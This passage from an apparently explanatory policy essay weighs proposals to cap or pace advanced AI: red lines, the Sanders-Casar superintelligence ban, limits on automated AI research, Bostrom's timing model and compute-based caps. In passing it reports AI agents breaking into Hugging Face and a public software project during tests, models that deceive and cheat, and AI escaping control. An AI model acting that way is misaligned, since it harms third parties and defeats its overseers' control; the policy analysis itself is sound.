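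Other proposals leave the details to diplomacy. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines, which are limits that no country or company may cross, whatever it hopes to gain. They proposed that no AI should seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, launch serious cyberattacks, deceive its makers, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures had signed when it appeared in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. It suggested some, including bans on self-replication and on systems that people cannot shut down, but left the final list to governments. The current US administration is unlikely to help. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control"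 AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same week as Trump's speech. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and as one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

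The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include the ability to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the sponsors threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty" in their summary.

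Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and might modify itself to get around human control. A system would need all three traits to qualify, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill requires only one precursor trait and so covers far more. For example, a poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and a spam filter that retrains itself every night modifies its own functions. A court might excuse both because neither is likely to lead to superintelligence, but "could lead to" is a vague test for a crime.

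Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already sell. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which warned that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits listed in the bill. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Casar had already responded to a broader form of this complaint in September, when, Roll Call reports, he said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring. But a law could spare most AI and still make every leading general model illegal. Sanders and Casar give a better answer in their summary, which says the new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might therefore be able to keep a model by removing the banned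 trait. That could work for some kinds of weapons knowledge, but removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because it draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful to a hospital or a bank.

Sanders might accept the objection. He told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but gives it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) wants a federal AI agency and could imagine a pause lasting several years, but he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

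### Four tests and three cases

Aguirre argues that governments should define what they prohibit as precisely as possible, and that the prohibition should be practical to enforce. The table compares four rules on both criteria and on how well they separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

| Rule | Can regulators see a breach before training? | Is the definition crisp? | Does it catch harmless systems? | Does it miss dangerous ones? |
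|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Usually, from the chips and time a developer plans to use | Fairly, once counting rules exist | Yes, if they are large | Yes, if they are small or efficient |
| Ban on superintelligence | No, only guess at it | No, it depends on the tests and on which humans set the standard | Few | Yes, anything dangerous below that level |
| Ban on long-term planning agents | Partly, from the training method | Partly, but someone must decide how long and how capable | Some, such as a planner for a shipping company | Yes, such as a chatbot that scaffolding turns into an agent |
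| Ban on self-improvement | Partly, from how a laboratory works | Only if it names specific acts | Yes, such as ordinary coding assistants | Yes, if people do the research |

The caps have their clearest advantage before training, because a developer knows how many chips it has ordered but may not know what a model can do until the model exists. Even then, the developer may be unsure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

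A property ban can also discourage developers from testing their models. If possessing a model with a banned property is a crime, a company that tests thoroughly may produce evidence against itself. If the law punished only intentional violations, a developer could protect itself by running no tests. This is a reason to punish recklessness too, despite Reason's objection.

Suppose a laboratory wants to use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model on every known protein. The model would only predict the shapes of proteins. Aguirre's training cap would prohibit it, although it would be a tool by his definition. A ban on self-improvement, escape or long-term planning would allow it. The Sanders-Casar bill might not, because it also contains a compute threshold. It would pause work on systems that take 10²⁵ operations or more to train until the new department has its staff and rules in place, and developers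 would then need a charter. The model might also have a precursor trait, since a program that models proteins well enough to design medicines could perhaps help someone design a toxin.

Now suppose another company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 took. The model can do AI research on its own, from coming up with experiments and running them to training better models. Neither the compute cap nor the bill's pause covers it. It also falls below Aguirre's reporting threshold, although his licensing rules and his footnote on self-improvement could still apply. The precursor ban clearly covers it, but a regulator might never hear of the model unless an employee came forward.

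Both approaches have difficulty with a chain of small improvements. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, legally under the 10²⁷ cap, suggests ways to improve itself, and engineers apply them one at a time. If each round of fine-tuning uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the company can complete 100 rounds before it reaches the cap. If each round makes the model 2% better at some task, its performance ends up about 7.2 times the original. Aguirre's accounting would eventually stop the fine-tuning because it counts all the compute used to train the model over its history. It would limit improvements in scaffolding much less, since they may need hardly any new training.

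A property ban could apply from the first round, but no single 2% improvement "greatly" accelerates anything. Regulators would have to judge the whole chain of improvements by comparing the current model with one from a fixed date. If they compared it only with the previous version, the company could keep making small improvements indefinitely.

### Where a line on self-improvement could fall

In November 2026 Casar proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), a narrower measure than the full bill. He posted "Ban RSI" and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason notes that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

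The term "recursive self-improvement" suggests a program that rewrites its own code. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that such self-transforming agents have no natural role in recursive improvement, and that automated research is the more direct route. Much as he expected, AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, while employees choose projects and decide what to release. Banning programs that alter themselves would leave nearly all of this legal, but banning the use of AI in AI research would outlaw the laboratories' routine work, as well as a student's use of a coding assistant to train a small model.

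Congress could instead limit how much AI may speed up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 trying to measure that effect at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. On a simple reading, without AI's help, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times its old pace.

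This is strong evidence that the feedback has begun, but it would be a poor basis for a criminal charge. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The public cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

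If the law had set a limit at a factor of two, it would almost immediately have been unclear whether Anthropic had passed it. In August, the company's public report said the speedup from AI was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, where Anthropic also wrote that it might plausibly have passed two overall. Anthropic's own safety policy has a similar problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

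A law could also require human approval, as the scientists in Beijing suggested. This rule would be easier to enforce than a speed limit because inspectors can check whether someone approved a change. But approval may mean very little, since the head of a research team could end up clicking "yes" to whatever the AI advises, like the chief executive Aguirre imagines.

Requiring approval would be more effective if the reviewer had to understand the change. Suppose AI agents propose 2,000 changes a day to the code that trains the next model, and each takes 15 minutes to review properly. The reviews would take 500 hours, or a full day's work for more than 60 engineers. To comply, the company would have to hire those engineers or let the agents propose fewer changes. The rule would limit research to a pace people can follow, which is close to the purpose of Aguirre's cap on operating speed.

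The most workable ban would probably target particular acts. For example, a law could forbid an AI to start a large training run, change the weights of a leading model, or choose which trained version to keep, unless a named employee has reviewed the decision and can explain it. Computers can log all of these acts. The law would have to cover improvements to any advanced model, because a ban limited to literal self-improvement would let two models improve each other. The law would still allow AI to write most of the code, so it would slow the feedback loop without ending it. People who think even this pace is too dangerous would need a broader ban.

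### Limits on research as well as compute

Better software can raise an AI's abilities without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what would happen if AI could fully automate AI software research. Companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. If software then became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many automated researchers. But the easy discoveries would run out. Progress would keep accelerating if each doubling of total research effort made the software more than twice as efficient, and would otherwise slow down. Chip production would not limit the process, so controls on new hardware alone might not stop it.

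This is why some proposals, including one by Scher and colleagues, would limit dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. If researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, a fixed cap allows more dangerous systems every year. Restricting the research would slow this process, and the compute limit would make a secret research program slower and easier to find.

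The small automated researcher shows how the two rules could work together. Its training run was too small to report, but one copy would not achieve much. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 working at human speed needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so a thousand copies running at that rate would need 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is at or above his reporting threshold for speed, and his definitions count copies that share results as one system. A regulator could therefore notice the project when it started operating, then use the property ban to stop it.

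The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines rules in this way. It prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including new ones. It also requires countries to declare certain listed chemicals above set quantities, so inspectors have amounts to check.

Restrictions on AI research would be harder to define and enforce. Useful experiments may need only a few chips, and a discovery can fit into a short paper. The same research may make a model both cheaper for a school to run and easier to turn into something dangerous. Banning publication would raise free-speech problems in the United States and deprive outside safety researchers of information they need. A ban in one country could also lead developers to move abroad. Aguirre expects this, so he would handle most prohibited development through international agreements. The Sanders-Casar bill would make such agreements a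 goal of US policy but would begin the domestic pause without waiting for them.

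## The case against stopping short of AGI

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging. People who want AGI built believe it could prevent most of these deaths, so they think each year of delay means more people die who could have been saved. Other critics of Aguirre expect AI to change society slowly, as electricity did, and think restricting who may develop it would do more harm than the technology itself.

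### What AGI might cure

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for the benefits of powerful AI in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He argued that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology, and that these discoveries could come far more often if there were many more talented researchers. He thought AI could fill that role by designing and running experiments itself instead of analyzing data for people, and might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

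In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Aguirre replies that the world already has millions of biologists and physicists, who could do much more with good tools. He concedes that cures would come later without AGI, but thinks they would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society.

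### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers of superintelligent AI widely known, has since tried to calculate how long people should be willing to wait for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

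In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to one in three.

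Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk. But people die in the meantime, so Bostrom looks for the date when further delay would lose as many years of life as it saves. His formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. The table applies it to a technology that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

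| Yearly reduction in risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 50% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is fast, the work is soon done.

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions to the model. The wait before launch usually gets longer if people value the near future more than the distant future, and it gets shorter if they expect life after the launch to be much better. He also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").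 Aguirre would stop before AGI exists. If Bostrom is right, each year of safety research achieves less at that stage than it would later.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military projects, or enforcement might require a dangerous amount of surveillance. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, a particular concern with Aguirre's caps, which have no end date. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

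### How much the calculation proves

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Bostrom uses 2.5% because he assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Most people alive today are fairly young, so fewer will die in the next few years than he assumes. With the actual death rate, the 19% in the table would fall to about 6%, and the best wait would be several years longer. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correction would shrink over time.

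A bigger problem is that the model treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, it would be acceptable to kill 96% of people for certain if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would agree to that, even though average life expectancy would rise.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers object that people also care whether their children live well and whether humanity survives. Others point out that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics but thinks its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations,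 which is true but does not show that voters would accept a substantial risk of extinction in return for longer lives.

According to Bostrom, old and sick people should generally want AGI sooner, because they have less time to wait. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, disagrees. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the acceleration of AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

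Aguirre responds to concerns about delay by arguing that waiting, unlike a disaster, is reversible. If AGI turns out to offer an enormous benefit that tools cannot, people can still build it once they know how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" will share in the rewards. This argument is strong if the concern is humanity's survival but weaker for individuals, since anyone who dies during the wait loses the benefit permanently. At the current rate, more than 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay, although nobody knows how many of those deaths AGI would have prevented.

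Bostrom accepts that a much longer wait for superintelligence would be acceptable if less advanced AI produced effective treatments for aging. His disagreement with Aguirre therefore depends partly on what tool AI can achieve.

### What recent results say about tools

Aguirre claims that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". When he wrote this, he could point to narrow systems such as AlphaFold, but some of the most striking results since then have come from general models.

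In 2025 Microsoft introduced MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. In the company's own trials, it did far better than generalist physicians. The system has a narrow job, but it relies on general language models, which its scaffolding prompts to play a panel of doctors.

The mathematical results of 2026 also came from general models. An internal version of Claude found the results on lattice cryptography, and the proof of the local smoothing conjecture came from OpenAI's models, not from a theorem prover as specialized as AlphaFold.

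These results still fit Aguirre's idea of a tool in one respect, because people could get most of the benefit without letting the AI act in the world. A doctor can approve each test that MAI-DxO suggests. A model may search for a proof for hours without help, but it produces only text that people and proof-checking software can examine.

A model can be used as a tool without counting as one under Aguirre's rules. He counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and companies already sell general models as agents. Regulators who followed his essay might therefore have to treat the model behind a diagnostic assistant as AGI, even if the hospital's version could only give advice. To keep the benefits of such products, they would need either a reliable way to make general models passive or an exemption for products that restrict them.

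These results show that general models can do expert intellectual work. None of them is a cure, and they do not show that AGI would end most disease within ten years or that tool AI could not do so.

### Slowing down without stopping

Many people who want AGI built still want its developers to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause.

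The signatories quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI had just paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities.

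Amodei joined the call in September. He thinks the pause FLI proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from models too weak to act as agents. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, there is reason to be glad the 2023 pause never happened. Aguirre could answer that the same reasoning would always justify building one more dangerous model to study it.

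On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he outlines a law for the leading developers. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are large, and he believes that careful companies can build AI safely. His law would have five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
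- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
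- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes thresholds that would block more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, a new model could help build the next one at most about four times a year, even if training were instant. The wait would not limit how much each model improves on the last, so the thresholds in the last part of the law would have to prevent very large jumps.

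Under Aguirre's compute cap, a developer that reached 10²⁷ FLOP would have to stop until governments changed the limit, however slowly it had got there. Amodei's plan would let the developer continue after the required wait if its safety measures were good enough. Pacing by capability, like a ban on dangerous properties, would not depend on compute, but regulators would have to measure safety as well as capability.

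The plans overlap more on licensing, since both would let a regulator block the training of an unsafe model. They differ sharply on liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Aguirre would make AGI developers pay even if they had been careful.

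Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily, but its own waiting period is only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes to pressure to keep up with competitors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Both examples support the employees' point that companies can't slow down much on their own.

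A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would have the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The plan would still end in superintelligence, which Aguirre would permit only after a separate global decision.

Critics also question who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this by giving government the final say. Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that is wrong, a slower route to AGI mainly postpones the disaster.

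### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that Aguirre, Bostrom and Amodei share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

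Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them and from the adoption of those products. A laboratory may develop a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, connect it to patient records, train the staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

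On this view, most of the danger depends on how people use a model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish an advertisement for shoes from an attempt to steal passwords, so spam filters and secure logins may protect people better than limits on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor call this general approach resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model causes it. Resilience would still help if a dangerous model leaked or came from a country that ignored the caps.

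They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Limits on who may develop AI would leave development to a few approved companies, which would have less competition and more influence. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same two or three models, a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

Two attacks in 2026 are evidence against part of this view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise, and Mythos 5 attacked a public software project during a government test. Neither attack required hospitals or banks to adopt AI. Laboratories also start using new models for AI research almost immediately, so adoption is fast where Aguirre thinks it matters most. Rules that take effect when a product goes on sale would miss both the attacks and this research use.

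Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these attacks did little damage and that better computer security would have stopped them. That is a good argument for resilience, and Aguirre also wants stronger defenses, but it is less convincing as an argument against limits on development because attackers may improve faster than the systems they attack. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI, the caps would be a serious mistake, and if Aguirre is right, resilience alone would fail against a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, which would favor measures that both sides can use, such as incident reports and outside evaluators.

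### Who would hold the power

Aguirre agrees that AI could give a few companies or governments far too much power, but he thinks AGI would concentrate power more than any regulation would. A company that owned AGI could replace its employees and outcompete other firms, and an AGI that escaped control would hold the power itself. He therefore considers a ban on AGI the first step toward spreading power. This answers people who want AGI, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that such a system is coming. If they are right, the restrictions would have only drawbacks.

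He also proposes ways to share the power that tools would bring. Governments could develop AI under democratic oversight, or nonprofits could develop it, much as Mozilla develops a web browser. Their charters would require them to serve the public and meet strict safety standards. Public developers would give people an alternative to the large companies, although a government that both licensed and built AI could favor its own systems.

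To share the profits, AI companies could pay the people whose writing and other work they use as training data. Governments could also invest some of the tax they collect from AI companies in a fund that owns shares in those companies and pays dividends to the public. The fund would have to be very large to make much difference. If it owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion and received a 3% dividend, it could pay each of about 340 million Americans roughly $9 a year. The shares might also give the public a say in how a company is run, but only if the fund's managers voted.

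Aguirre proposes loyal AI assistants as a defense against manipulation, and he also expects them to give ordinary people more power. If an insurer used AI to reject a claim, the customer could have an equally capable assistant read the policy, find the error and write the appeal. Public agencies, nonprofits and certified companies would offer these assistants. They could help people deal with insurers and public offices on more equal terms, but they would not give people any say over who gets a license to develop AI.

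## Whether training and inference compute still limit capability

A compute cap can prevent superintelligence only if developers need enormous amounts of compute to build it. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argued that they do, because total training compute had proved a good guide to what general AI systems can do. But in a footnote, which he kept in the 2025 essay, he noted that the compute needed to reach a given performance in image recognition had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, he wrote, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Over five years, that rate compounds to a factor of about 98, so a fixed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would then allow roughly the performance that requires 10²⁹ FLOP today.

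### What scaling laws predict

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers score these predictions with a number called loss, which falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next. Loss is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

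In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented "scaling laws", which relate a model's loss to the size of its training run. In the simplest version, loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by about 11% again. Further progress takes more and more compute, but it is predictable enough for companies to forecast a large model's loss from small experiments.

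That regularity is the best argument for a cap, but it has limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a much lower cap than Aguirre does, discusses them in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A loss figure means little unless it can be connected to real abilities, which is hard. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

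### Better algorithms and better data

For language models, MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, though it adds that newer data suggest a much faster decline. Even at the threefold rate, a level of capability that required about seven times the cap when Aguirre published the essay 21 months ago can now be reached within it.

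*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) examines where gains in training efficiency come from. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, developers needed about 44 times less compute for the same performance after six years, or 1.9 times less each year.

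That is slower than Ho's estimate, but the largest of these runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the cap. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. Better designs may matter more for them, because much of the value of those designs is in keeping very large training runs stable.

Many improvements are "scale-dependent", meaning they help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design saves only 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. This supports Aguirre's case because developers could not benefit from methods that help only above the cap, and they would lose part of the benefit of some existing methods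 if an agency lowered the cap.

AI's growing role in research could quickly make a compute cap obsolete. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If better methods have doubled Anthropic's overall pace, as METR's assessment suggests, Cotra estimates that those gains must be growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. If they used to grow threefold a year, they would now grow 16- to 27-fold. Under a fixed cap, capability by this measure could then increase a hundredfold in about a year and a half instead of four years. The estimate is very uncertain.

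### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and distillation

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as math problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differed little in pretraining loss. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came after pretraining.

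Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the essay's accounting rules count it. But companies initially used so little compute for it that they could increase that amount many times over without adding much to the total. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected this phase to end, because tripling the compute for reinforcement learning would soon nearly triple total training compute. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of the total, the cap limits it too.

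Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. Their results generally improve as the chains get longer. Aguirre reports that GPT-4o scored 56% on a test of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored 78% and o3 scored 88%, while human experts averaged 70%.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models write more for each answer. He estimates that ten times more reinforcement learning helps about as much as letting a model write three times as much. If so, a model's abilities depend heavily on how much compute its user devotes to each answer, and a limit on training compute alone would leave that unrestricted. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress depends less on such compute than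 Ord suggests. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, but companies were increasing both reinforcement learning and inference at the time, so the timing does not settle the question.

Ord's objection is more damaging to laws that count only training compute, such as the EU's, than to Aguirre's plan, which also caps operating speed. But inference is getting more efficient too. GPT-4 originally needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match the speed of human thought, while Aguirre cites 3 × 10¹⁴ for a later model of similar ability. A cluster at the speed cap could run about 33,000 copies of the original GPT-4 at that speed, or 330,000 of the later model.

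Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. MIRI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. Both were close to the frontier when released, despite using at most a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. This is possible partly because developers can train new models on the outputs of stronger ones. The essay's rules would add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but a company that trains on a foreign rival's answers may not know how much compute the rival used. Still, students rarely surpass their teachers by much, so a cap that held back the largest models would probably slow the frontier, even if it did little to stop existing abilities from spreading.

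### The break in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining started improving quickly again this year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, measured on company code that the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

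According to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce steady breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Another jump in ability might come between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

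If the 2020 scaling law applied to OpenAI's code and only compute had improved, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken roughly 37 times GPT-4's compute, or 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 0.69 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under those assumptions, the cap would have allowed the mathematical breakthroughs but prevented the next jump. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach both levels, and a loss of 0.69 may already be possible below the cap.

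The cause of the break matters for Aguirre's plan because a cap stops bigger training runs but not better ideas. The METR chart plots loss against release dates, so it cannot show which of these caused the break. LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and moved on to larger runs. If so, the acceleration is mostly a one-time catch-up, and some of it depended on compute that a cap could have limited.

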